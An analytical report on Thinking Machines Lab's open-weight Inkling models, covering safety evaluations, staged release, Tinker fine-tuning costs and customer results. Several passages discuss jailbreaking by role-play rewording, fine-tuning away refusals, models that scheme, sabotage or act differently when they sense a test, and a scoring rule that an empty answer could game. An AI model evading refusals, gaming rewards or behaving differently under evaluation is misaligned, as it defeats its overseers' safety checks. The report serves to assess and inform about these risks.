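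At launch, Thinking Machines Lab claimed that Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of the open-weight models it compared on FORTRESS. Inkling led Nemotron by only 0.4 points in refusing harmful requests, a difference that would reach twice its standard error only on a test of more than 80,000 requests. The better argument for Inkling is that it refused fewer than half as many harmless requests as Nemotron did. The claim also depended on which models the company included. Two weeks later, the company published a table in which the open-weight MiniMax M2.7 scored 86.3% on the adversarial half of the test, eight points above Inkling, and 90.1% on the benign half.

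The same table shows how further training can change how often a model refuses requests. Between its preview and its release, Inkling-Small became more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 75.6% to 71.6%, and the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 94.1% to 96.9%.

The models score nearly the same on StrongREJECT. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Inkling's 98.6%, yet it failed on almost two-thirds of the adversarial requests in FORTRESS. A model can learn to refuse blunt requests and still comply with cleverly worded ones. In the model card, the company acknowledges that Inkling has an "occasional tendency to comply with role-play and indirectly framed prompts" on harmful topics.

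"Occasional" is a fair word for ordinary use, but an attacker can try again. If every rewording had an independent 22% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

1 − 0.78^10 ≈ 92%

The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the next. The company recommends filters such as Llama Guard, a model that classifies requests and answers. These make sense for a public chatbot, but an attacker with a private copy would leave them out.

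### What the company and its outside testers looked for

Thinking Machines Lab describes three sets of internal tests:

- Tests of dangerous "dual-use" fields, meaning those where the same knowledge can help or harm. They covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) and cyberattacks, and measured both what Inkling knew and whether it could apply the knowledge in realistic settings.
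- Tests of broader misuse, with direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model could use tools.
- Tests that paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, as text, images and sound.

Thinking Machines Lab also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the lab's internal specification for the model's behaviour. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in CBRN and cyberattacks. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety. Apollo Research tested for loss of control, in which a model works against the people in charge of it. Its tests covered scheming, sabotage and whether Inkling could tell when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better there than elsewhere.

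In some tests, the company and outside testers used conversations with many turns to check for flattery, manipulation, emotional dependence on the model, and agreement with delusional beliefs. Replies that look harmless individually can cause harm when repeated, for example by encouraging a delusion.

The company concluded that Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models and that releasing it was unlikely to add material risk beyond theirs. Of these tests, it published scores only for FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. According to the company's summary of the outside work, the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models or, "where relevant," no meaningfully weaker safeguards. The summary doesn't specify which finding applies to which area, or how close any result was.

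The conclusion is easiest to accept for CBRN and cyberattacks, because an attacker can choose among open models and gains little from a new one that is no better than the rest. The argument is weaker for vulnerable users. A teenager on a companion app doesn't choose the model behind it, and if other open models respond badly to talk of self-harm, matching them is a poor result.

The comparison is also weak for audio, because no other open-weight model of Inkling's size in the launch table had audio scores. "In line with other open-weight models" must therefore refer either to much smaller models or to tests without audio. The company says it considered whether Inkling's several kinds of input made harmful abilities easier to use, but it didn't publish its findings.

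For loss of control, Thinking Machines Lab compared Inkling with the strongest public models and found it "materially below frontier capabilities". This is reassuring about how much damage the model could do, but less so about whether it tries to deceive people, since a weak model can attempt sabotage and fail.

### Testing without the refusals

In the test most relevant to an open-weight release, Thinking Machines removed the safeguards itself by fine-tuning versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran these versions through the dual-use tests. The company reports that they gave no new uplift on CBRN and cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. If so, removing Inkling's refusals does not expose unusually dangerous knowledge.

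Training a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse reveals what it already knows. An attacker could also train it on specialised material, which could teach it more. OpenAI tested the effects of both kinds of training on its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it used reinforcement learning on hacking exercises in which the model has to break into a practice system. The trained model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model.

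Thinking Machines credits OpenAI for the general method, but says only that its own variants were optimised to comply. Its results are therefore best read as a minimum for what a skilled attacker could get out of Inkling. How much more an attacker could get depends on data, money and expertise.

OpenAI also opened its method to more scrutiny. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methodology in an early draft of the study and published its review. This check was limited because METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. Still, outsiders can read both OpenAI's method and METR's criticism of it, whereas for Inkling they have only the company's own account, which is a few paragraphs long.

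### The argument from existing models

Thinking Machines argues that withholding Inkling would have protected almost nobody, because models at least as strong in the dangerous fields were already available for download, defenders already had to cope with them, and removing Inkling's refusals didn't reveal much more capability. The argument is reasonable in Inkling's case. Inkling clearly trailed GLM 5.2 on command-line work, so it would be surprising if it were far better at hacking, though general benchmarks don't measure skill with pathogens.

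Repeated use of this argument can let risk accumulate. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of dangerous skill, and developers treat an increase of up to two points as immaterial. One developer releases a model that scores 42%, which becomes the new baseline, so the next can release one that scores 44%. After ten such releases, the best open model scores 60%, even though no developer considered its own increase material.

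A developer can avoid this by setting d to zero and never exceeding the best existing model. Thinking Machines says that neither of its first two models extended the dangerous frontier, so it may have met that standard. But even with d at zero, the least cautious developer decides what everyone else may release. If one company publishes a model that can design a serious cyberattack, every other company can cite it to justify releasing a model that is equally capable of doing so.

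A model can add no new risk and still be unsafe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) criticises treating openness as a goal in itself when the conditions for opening models safely are "unclear or unproven", and proposes tiers of access instead. Under such a system, a developer would have to show that its own model was safe enough for the next tier, whatever its competitors had done.

Thinking Machines Lab calls the finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to that frontier. It also argues that defences can improve between releases, so a model that would have been dangerous a year earlier may be acceptable if hospitals and software companies have used the time to fix their systems.

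Microsoft and the other signatories of the industry letter reply that when attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that relying on closed models isn't safe either, because those can be breached or misused. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, more than a hundred companies backed the letter, including NVIDIA, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. The post also reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and argues that the letter doesn't really address this.

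The defenders' argument is good for cybersecurity, where the skill that finds a vulnerability can also help fix it. It is much weaker for biology, because protecting a population is much harder than patching a server. Even in cybersecurity, it supports giving defenders access more clearly than it supports publishing weights, because a developer can give defenders a hosted model before attackers get it but can't do this with published weights. The best reason to go beyond hosting is that some defenders need their own copy, for example because they can't send confidential code to somebody else's servers.

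### Staged release

The July essay starts from two questions: whether the model is safe, and whether the "ecosystem" around it is ready. This ecosystem is everyone who would have to deal with misuse, such as organisations that patch their systems, teams that catch attacks in progress and researchers who build defensive tools. These people learn by working with capable models, but widening access also gives the models to some people who will misuse them. The company's approach is to widen access in stages, each time choosing "the most open option the evidence supports".

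A release might begin by letting a small group of users send requests to the model, then open to the public with monitoring, and end with published weights. Thinking Machines gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. It first gave access to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare.

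Thinking Machines adds a stage between hosted use and open weights, in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. Fine-tuning gives someone who wants to misuse the model more power than sending requests does, but the provider can still monitor the work and revoke access. The idea is sound, though it also suits the company's commercial interests, because its main paid product, Tinker, works this way.

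Murati had seen a similar dilemma at OpenAI. According to Axios, she was there in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse. Axios also noted that releasing Inkling openly did not commit the company to opening its later models. The essay confirms this, saying that the stages don't automatically end with the release of weights.

The policy has no rule for when to stop. The company acknowledges that it hasn't decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what increase in capability should pause a release, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Until then, "the most open option the evidence supports" could justify almost any decision, and outsiders can't tell in advance what result would keep a model closed.

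### The policy in use

Thinking Machines published the essay after releasing its first two models. It had released Inkling's weights the same day the model became available on Tinker, after outside testing. It held back Inkling-Small's weights for two weeks, until it had finished testing.

Inkling 2 Small was the first real use of the staged approach. Thinking Machines Lab made it available on Tinker on November 5 but kept the weights closed, citing the July essay. It planned to release the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Customers could fine-tune the model immediately but could not download the results until the weights came out. On November 7 the weights were not yet on Hugging Face, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저*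 (2026).

This order gave the company a chance to change its mind, which it did not have with Inkling once the files were public. But a week is very little time for patterns of misuse to appear and for defenders to act on them. Announcing a release date before the tests were complete suggests that the company expected the model to pass. Earlier internal tests may have justified that expectation. The company had also let people try early versions in the coding program OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha, but to assess coding performance, not safety.

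More was at stake with Inkling 2 Small than with Inkling in July. Unlike Inkling, it scored close to the best open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis expected it to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. At least on general ability, Thinking Machines was close to the point where it could no longer justify a release by pointing to stronger models that were already available.

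The risk of misuse depends on a model's size as well as its ability. Most people use Inkling through a host that could notice abuse, but Inkling 2 Mini can run on a laptop, where no host sees what people do with it. A staged release can delay this unmonitored use but can't prevent it once the weights are public.

### Separating dangerous knowledge from general ability

Thinking Machines hopes that removing dangerous documents from the pretraining data will keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing the model's refusals would then not be enough to recover that knowledge. The company reasons that much of biology depends on particular experimental findings, such as protocols, reagents and conditions, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out for itself.

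The best evidence for this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and did no worse on unrelated subjects.

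However, the models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. This is a serious limitation for a model like Inkling, which can search the web and read up to a million tokens at once. Filtering would still help where the information is hard to find, but a malicious user who already has the right papers would only need a model that can understand them.

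Filtering may also work better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. The filtering reduced a 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical ability as much as making training about 7,000 times less efficient would have, and the effect increased with model size. Inkling has more than 500 times as many parameters, so the trend may not continue that far.

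One objection to filtering is that a sufficiently capable model could infer what was removed. A commenter on a post by O'Brien argued that a model with a good knowledge of chemistry and biology should be able to work out how to make explosives or bioweapons. O'Brien found it hard to reconcile the positive results with OpenAI's negative ones, and called for more public research. Thinking Machines accepts that a model might reason its way to the missing information, and that dangerous science may be too hard to separate cleanly from ordinary science. It treats filtering as a research question and does not offer it as a reason to consider Inkling safe.

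Harmful skills look harder to separate from useful ones in cybersecurity than in biology. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers, and Thinking Machines trains its models heavily on coding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests training models on skills that favour defenders, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, and then measuring how much the training helps defenders and attackers. A good result would be training that helps defenders a lot and attackers only a little, provided that an attacker couldn't undo the difference with more fine-tuning.

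### Fine-tuned versions and independent tests

The company markets Inkling as a model for customers to modify, and any change can affect its safety. A customer who trains it on insurance claims may unintentionally weaken its refusals, because the new data contains no examples of refusals. Training a model on one narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. The grants announcement cites research by Betley and colleagues on this effect, which is called "emergent misalignment".

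At launch, Thinking Machines said it was still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects safety. On August 24, it offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits to work on this and related problems. These include how to make safeguards survive later training, how to estimate the worst an attacker could do with a given amount of time and data, and how to measure marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do. Weeks earlier, the company had based its decision to release Inkling on a judgement of marginal risk. That judgement may well be right, but the company evidently doesn't think anyone has a settled way to measure marginal risk.

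As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent safety assessment of the released Inkling or of a customer's fine-tuned version. The four outside testers were independent organisations, but Thinking Machines commissioned them, chose their topics and summarised their results. Cognition separately tested Inkling for censorship, not dangerous skills.

Much of the missing testing would be easy. Anyone with access to Inkling can run FORTRESS on it before and after an ordinary fine-tuning job and compare the adversarial and benign scores. A drop in the adversarial score would show that fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, and a drop in the benign score would show that it had made the model overcautious. Customers who plan to offer a fine-tuned Inkling to the public should at least run this test, because the 78.0% in the model card applies only to the model as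 Thinking Machines released it.

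## Customers adapting Inkling through fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab gives Inkling's weights away and earns its revenue from Tinker, where customers pay to train models and run them. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* that the company was not aiming to make money from Inkling itself. Anyone who downloads the weights and trains them elsewhere pays the company nothing, so the plan depends on enough customers preferring Tinker to doing the work themselves.

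It also depends on a fine-tuned open-weight model doing a particular job better or more cheaply than a general closed one. Tinker's customers have good evidence of this, but their best-documented results come from models other than Inkling.

### How Tinker works

The customer supplies the training data and a Python script, which runs on an ordinary computer. Thinking Machines runs the model on its own graphics chips and carries out the script's instructions. Thinking Machines' *tinker-cookbook* lists three main commands:

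- `forward_backward` runs a batch of examples through the model and computes how its trainable parameters should change.
- `optim_step` makes the change.
- `sample` gets answers from the current version of the model.

For supervised fine-tuning, the script repeats the first two commands until it has gone through the examples a few times. For reinforcement learning, it samples several attempts at each task, scores them with the customer's own rule, and uses the scores to decide which attempts to reinforce. The customer controls the data, the scoring and the learning method. The service handles scheduling, allocates chips and stores checkpoints, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025).

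After fine-tuning, the customer can download the checkpoint and run it on another host or on their own machines. One user, deburky, downloaded a fine-tuned Inkling-Small checkpoint and published it as *Inkling-Small LoRA*. Anyone can load it on top of the public Inkling-Small weights with a few lines of code.

The training examples still pass through Thinking Machines' servers. A bank or hospital that can't allow this would have to train on its own hardware instead of through Tinker.

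### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model. Tinker instead uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters as they are and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If a layer multiplies its input x by a large matrix W, the adapted layer computes

y = Wx + s · B(Ax)

where A and B are two thin matrices and s is a fixed scaling number. Training changes only A and B. Their shared inner dimension, r, is the rank.

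Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million parameters. At rank 8, A is 8 by 1,000 and B is 1,000 by 8, so the adapter has 16,000 parameters, or 1.6% as many. The saving is greater for larger matrices. In Inkling, the matrix that produces a layer's queries is 6,144 by 8,192 and has about 50 million parameters. A rank-32 adapter, the size deburky used, would have about 459,000, or 0.9% as many.

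This saves memory during training, because the optimiser only has to track the adapter. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* reports that LoRA also lets Thinking Machines use the same pool of computing power for several training runs. Because the model is nearly two terabytes, sharing one copy among customers is a large saving.

However, the adapter can change each matrix in only r independent directions. That should be enough to teach a model a house style or a way of judging documents, but may be too little for a large body of new knowledge. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. This is plausible, since in reinforcement learning an attempt at a task often gives the model only one piece of information, whether it succeeded.

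### Inkling and the letter "e"

For the launch, Thinking Machines Lab asked Inkling to fine-tune itself on Tinker. The goal was to write lipograms, texts that avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". Inkling wrote the training job, including a scoring rule and an instruction to give long, natural answers without the letter. The rule gives 0 to any answer containing "e" or "E" and 10 to any other.

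The log shows supervised fine-tuning on 32 batches of examples, each used three times, for a total of 96 training steps. The settings suggest that Inkling wrote its own examples under the instruction and kept those that scored 10, without a stronger model as a teacher. After about 27 minutes, the program reported a pass and prepared to switch to the new version.

The demonstration is decent evidence that Inkling can write and run a working Tinker job, but much weaker evidence that it learns well from customers' data, because the goal was easy to score. A program can check thousands of lipograms in a second at almost no cost, and it always gives the same result for the same text. An investment firm that wants to know which news articles matter has to pay experts to read them, and the experts may disagree.

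The instruction was to write long, natural text, but even this scoring rule doesn't check for that. An empty answer gets full marks, and so does a model that replies "I do not know" to every question. The company didn't publish the share of answers without an "e" before and after training, or any test of whether the answers had become less useful.

### Bridgewater's results with Qwen and Kimi

The customer Ghaffary named was Bridgewater Associates, a large hedge fund. Its researchers described their work in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published two weeks before Inkling's release. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on six tasks from investors' daily work, such as deciding whether an article is relevant or where the boilerplate in an email begins.

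| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the final method | 84.7% |
| Best closed model tested | 78.2% |

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies the closed model as GPT-5.5. The trained model made 30% fewer mistakes (15.3 versus 21.8 per 100 documents) and cost 13.8 times less per task. It also passed the 80% threshold that Bridgewater's investors wanted before relying on such a system.

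The comparison was reasonably fair to the closed models. Experts had rewritten the models' instructions, which raised accuracy from about 50% to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt optimisation gave no further gain. But outsiders can't repeat the test because the documents and the experts' labels are private.

Bridgewater needed a lot of skill to get this result. Its first labels, from non-experts, were often wrong, so the researchers trained a model on them and sent every example where the model disagreed with the label to an expert. In tests of the final method, removing the alternating batches from the six tasks, the improved loss function or the regular comparison with a teacher model lowered accuracy to between 72% and 75%, below GPT-5.5. A customer who uploads a folder of examples and runs a standard job could easily end up with a model worse than a closed one.

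Bridgewater's next project, described in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), used Tinker to train Kimi K2.6 to turn plain-language questions into database queries. The model answered 91.4% correctly at 3.5 cents per question, while the best closed models scored in the mid-80s. Taking a vote among 16 attempts raised its score to 92.97% and the cost to 56 cents. The researchers compare this with a human score of 92.96%, but that score is from the original benchmark, whereas the model was tested on a version in which they and others had corrected many errors.

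They published this work in August, when Inkling was already on Tinker, but they had probably chosen a model before July, so the timing doesn't show that they tried Inkling and rejected it. Both projects are good evidence for Tinker and for fine-tuning, but they aren't evidence for or against Inkling.

### Bespoke Labs' results with Inkling

Bespoke Labs' *Personalizing Inkling for your Code Repository with Post-Training*, from September, gives the most detailed public result on the full-size Inkling. Bespoke Labs, which builds training environments for AI agents, wanted to make Inkling better at repairing one code library, fontTools. Each task contained two bugs, one described in the instructions and one that the model had to find by itself.

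The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.8 solve 58 such tasks and trained Inkling on 146 of Claude's successful attempts. They then trained Inkling further with reinforcement learning on 92 more tasks. They tested each version ten times on ten unseen fontTools tasks and on ten from another library, SQLGlot, which they had left out of training. They also ran two public benchmarks.

| Test | Inkling | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
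|---|---|---|---|
| fontTools | 0% | 52% | 57% |
| SQLGlot | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 35.7% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 53.6% | 53.1% | 56.7% |

The rise from 0% to 52% is far too large to be luck, but the five extra points from reinforcement learning could be luck, because there are only ten different tasks and ten attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

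Inkling improved almost as much on SQLGlot as on fontTools, so it can't have learned mainly about fontTools. Bespoke Labs suggests that it either picked up general repair skills or got better at this particular kind of puzzle. Judging from the logs, it more likely learned a simple habit of running all the tests, which is an obvious way to find a bug that nobody has mentioned. Before training, Inkling ran the full set of tests 4 times in 100 attempts on fontTools and never on SQLGlot. After supervised fine-tuning, it ran them 2.5 times per attempt on fontTools and nearly five times on SQLGlot. A useful control would be to tell the original Inkling to run every test before it finishes, which might produce part of the gain without training. Thinking Machines later recognised a similar weakness, and lists verifying work without being asked among the improvements in Inkling 2 Small.

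The reduction in tokens may matter more to customers. Supervised fine-tuning cut Inkling's output by 44% on Terminal-Bench and 27% on SWE-bench Lite, with almost no change in its scores. Both tests used tasks unlike the training data. Inkling was already brief for a large open-weight model, so these cuts are a good sign that customers can make it cheaper to run without losing general ability.

### Cognition's SWE-2 Flash

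The most prominent product built on the Inkling family is Cognition's coding model SWE-2 Flash. *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (November 2026) confirmed that it started from Inkling-Small, the smaller Inkling model.

| Test | Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash | GLM 5.3 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2% | 24.0% | 14.2% | 27.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9% | 20.0% | 41.8% | 39.2% |
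| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4% | 60.1% | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro v2 Hard | 56.5% | 89.9% | 88.2% | 90.2% |

These are large gains over Inkling-Small, but the results against rival models are mixed. SWE-2 Flash beat GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, by ten points on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it got less than half of GLM's score. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model that customers can use without training anything, did better than SWE-2 Flash on three of the four tests and was less than a point behind on the other.

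Few customers could copy Cognition's method. Before reinforcement learning, Cognition trained Inkling-Small on "a few trillion tokens" of code, scientific articles and other text, a stage called mid-training. At Tinker's November price of $1.73 per million training tokens for Inkling-Small, three trillion tokens would cost about $5.2 million. Cognition doesn't mention Tinker in the announcement, and LoRA is poorly suited to training on that much data. Cognition probably trained the open weights on other machines. If so, Thinking Machines may have earned little or nothing from the best-known use of its models.

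The training also raised Inkling-Small's score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, from 11.3% to 34.8%. Thinking Machines had tested versions of its models trained to comply with harmful requests. Cognition's result shows that a well-funded group can add skills as well as remove refusals. Cognition withheld SWE-2 Flash's weights from the public for this reason.

Cognition's larger models start from Kimi. In September, Cognition built SWE-2 on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, and reinforcement learning added 5–6 points on many benchmarks, far less than Inkling-Small gained. Kimi K3 had already been trained extensively for coding, so it had less room to improve. Cognition used Kimi K3 again for its next flagship, which scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, according to *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). Cognition evidently considers Inkling-Small a good base for a cheap, fast model, and a Chinese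 model a better one for its strongest product.

### What it costs

At launch, Inkling cost $1.87 per million input tokens and $4.68 per million output tokens on Tinker with a 64,000-token context, according to Artificial Analysis. In November, those prices were unchanged, and training cost $5.61 per million tokens.

Take an insurer that wants Inkling to sort claims. It has 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 60 million training tokens and costs about $337. It then processes a million claims a month, with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output for each:

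- Input: 3 billion tokens × $1.87 per million = $5,610
- Output: 500 million tokens × $4.68 per million = $2,340

The monthly bill is $7,950, more than 20 times the cost of the training. Reasoning could raise it much further, because Inkling's reasoning counts as output. If each claim took 25,000 tokens, Inkling's average on the Intelligence Index in July, output alone would cost $117,000 a month. Bespoke Labs' token savings could therefore be worth far more than a training job costs.

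Thinking Machines also announced a temporary 50% discount at launch, but it's unclear whether the $1.87 and $4.68 already included it. *Models & Pricing* listed the same two prices in mid-November without a discount label, so either the company kept the discounted prices or these were the full prices and early customers paid half. Long inputs became cheaper, though. At launch, the prices were doubled for a context of 256,000 tokens, but in November only the training price was.

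Other hosts charge less to run the standard model. LLM Reference lists Baseten at $1.00 for input and $4.05 for output, which would cut the insurer's bill to $5,025. A host may charge more for a private fine-tuned version, though. Thinking Machines has matched those prices in a beta service with a waiting list for production use. Cloudflare says one of Tinker's interfaces for Inkling is meant for low-traffic testing and internal use. If customers train on Tinker and then move to another host, that host gets the larger and more regular part of their spending.

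The insurer could also run its own copy. The compressed version needs at least four B300 chips, which at an assumed rental price of $5 an hour each would cost $14,600 a month whether or not anyone uses them. Self-hosting would be cheaper than Baseten only above about 2.9 million claims a month, and the insurer would also need engineers and spare capacity for busy hours. For most customers, privacy and control are better reasons than cost to host Inkling themselves.

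### Reasons to choose Inkling, and reasons not to

The best argument for an open-weight model is the control it gives customers. A customer who has the weights and a downloaded adapter can keep using both after a supplier changes its prices or withdraws a model. Tinker's customers have some reason to care, because Thinking Machines retired a version of Qwen3-235B in June and Kimi K2.5 in July. Executives also worry about giving their data to the makers of closed models. Axios cited Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, who had said that such models were too expensive and that their protection of intellectual property was unclear.

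All of this applies equally to other open-weight models, and Tinker offers many of them. The next table gives the insurer's monthly bill for each model at Tinker's November prices for a context of 256,000 tokens, assuming they all use the same number of tokens. The last column gives each model's score on version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

| Model | Training, per million tokens | Monthly bill | Index |
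|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | $11.23 | $7,950 | 13 |
| Inkling-Small | $3.47 | $2,460 | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | $3.00 | $1,400 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.98 | $3,600 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $7.46 | $4,890 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | $14.58 | $17,415 | 32 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $32.00 | $30,500 | 46 |

By November, Inkling was hard to recommend for text because three other models on Tinker, including one of Thinking Machines' own, scored higher and cost less. The main case for Inkling is audio, which only it and Inkling-Small accept among the models Tinker lists, though Inkling-Small is much cheaper.

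Cognition's work with Inkling-Small shows that a model's score before fine-tuning isn't enough to tell how good it will be afterwards. Inkling might learn faster than its rivals or retain more from its customers' data, but nobody appears to have published a test that fine-tunes Inkling and another open-weight model on the same data with the same budget. So the evidence for Thinking Machines Lab's claim that Inkling can learn rapidly comes mostly from the company's own training and a small experiment by Bespoke Labs.

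Inkling's size also reduces the savings that make fine-tuning attractive. Bridgewater's model uses 22 billion parameters per token and Inkling uses 41 billion. If cost rises in proportion, a 13.8-fold saving would shrink to about sevenfold.

Closed models keep improving, which could erase a fine-tuned model's lead. Bridgewater's model led GPT-5.5 by 6.5 points, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. But general progress doesn't always help with a narrow task. Bridgewater found GPT-5.4 only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2, at 43% higher cost. A customer can also repeat the training on a newer open-weight model. The old adapter won't fit, but the customer can reuse the examples and the scoring rule, and in the insurer's case the new training job would cost a few hundred dollars. Customers can therefore easily switch from Inkling to another model and keep using Tinker,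 so Thinking Machines' business could do well even if few people choose Inkling.

### Signs of demand

There is little public evidence of demand for Inkling. Hugging Face showed four downloads two days after the release, but that count was clearly out of date, since several companies were already hosting the model. Thinking Machines doesn't appear to have published Tinker's revenue or the share of Tinker customers who train Inkling.

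The best sign of demand for the Inkling family is that Cognition, which has a large coding business, spent heavily on improving Inkling-Small and now sells the result. The clearest commercial signal for the larger Inkling is negative, as the host Doubleword replaced it with Nemotron 3 Ultra on October 30 despite Inkling's better benchmark scores. Doubleword didn't give a reason and has shut down other models too. Nemotron has little more than half as many parameters and so needs much less memory, which may have mattered more than a small difference in benchmark scores.

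## Inkling as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models

Bridgewater and Cognition, two American companies with well-documented success in fine-tuning, did much of that work on Chinese models. Journalists and commentators quickly presented Inkling as an American replacement when it came out. Its value as a replacement depends on how well it performs and whether its American origin solves a problem for customers.

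### Who presented it this way

On July 15, Cai wrote for Reuters that Inkling could serve as "one of the few alternatives" to popular Chinese models, and Ghaffary wrote that Thinking Machines could be "filling a void in the US market". The next day, Willison welcomed Inkling as a "new viable contender" alongside NVIDIA's Nemotron and Google's Gemma 4. According to SiliconANGLE, Futurum Group analyst Mitch Ashley told the Wall Street Journal that Inkling gave Western companies "a credible alternative". The newsletter post *Thinky's Twinky Inkling* cheered "USA! USA!" The investor Tunguz called models like Inkling "the pickup truck of American AI", meaning a plain, sturdy base that customers can adapt.

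Thinking Machines presented Inkling in its announcement as a model to customize, and Axios also emphasized customization. The announcement doesn't mention China or competition between countries. But four of the five open-weight rivals in the company's main table are Chinese, and the company emphasized that it had trained Inkling against censorship, a common worry about Chinese models. No US official appears to have commented publicly on Inkling itself.

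### The field in July 2026

At the end of April, the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from Chinese companies, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The two highest-scoring models from other countries were Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super. The main Chinese developers were Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, MiniMax, Xiaomi (MiMo) and Alibaba (Qwen).

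In November 2025, Lambert and Brand (2025) listed the American labs building serious open models and found a number comparable to China's. But the United States lacked a large open model near the top. Meta had led the field with its Llama models, but turned to closed ones after the disappointing Llama 4 in 2025. OpenAI released two open-weight models that year and otherwise sold closed ones. Google's Gemma 4 31B is small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and IBM's Granite was another family of models that developers could adapt.

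Inkling wasn't the first American model of 2026 to invite comparison with Chinese open-weight models. Data Phoenix reported that Arcee, a startup, had promoted its Trinity-Large-Thinking as "the strongest open model ever released outside of China". NVIDIA then released Nemotron 3 Ultra. Inkling was modestly better than Nemotron 3 Ultra but still well behind GLM-5.2.

Scores don't show which models companies use, and the evidence on usage is poor. Cai wrote that businesses had "flocked" to Chinese models as alternatives to expensive closed ones. Bridgewater and Cognition are examples, as is the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Download counts don't measure usage well, because a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people counts the same as a student who tries it for an afternoon. In a November 14 essay for the newsletter he runs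 with Brand, Lambert points out that the most valuable uses of open models are on private infrastructure, where outsiders can't count them. Chinese models probably led in use as well as in scores, but nobody has a reliable figure for how large their lead in use was.

### Why the origin of a model might matter

Censorship is the best-documented concern. Companies in China must register a generative AI service with the government before its public launch and maintain a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, according to CEIAS, a European research institute that studies Asia. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered. To discourage excessive caution, the rules also allow a model to refuse no more than 5% of harmless test questions. A model can meet this limit and still refuse every harmless question about Chinese politics. If 40 of 1,000 harmless questions touch on that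 subject, a model that refuses only those 40 passes with a refusal rate of 4%.

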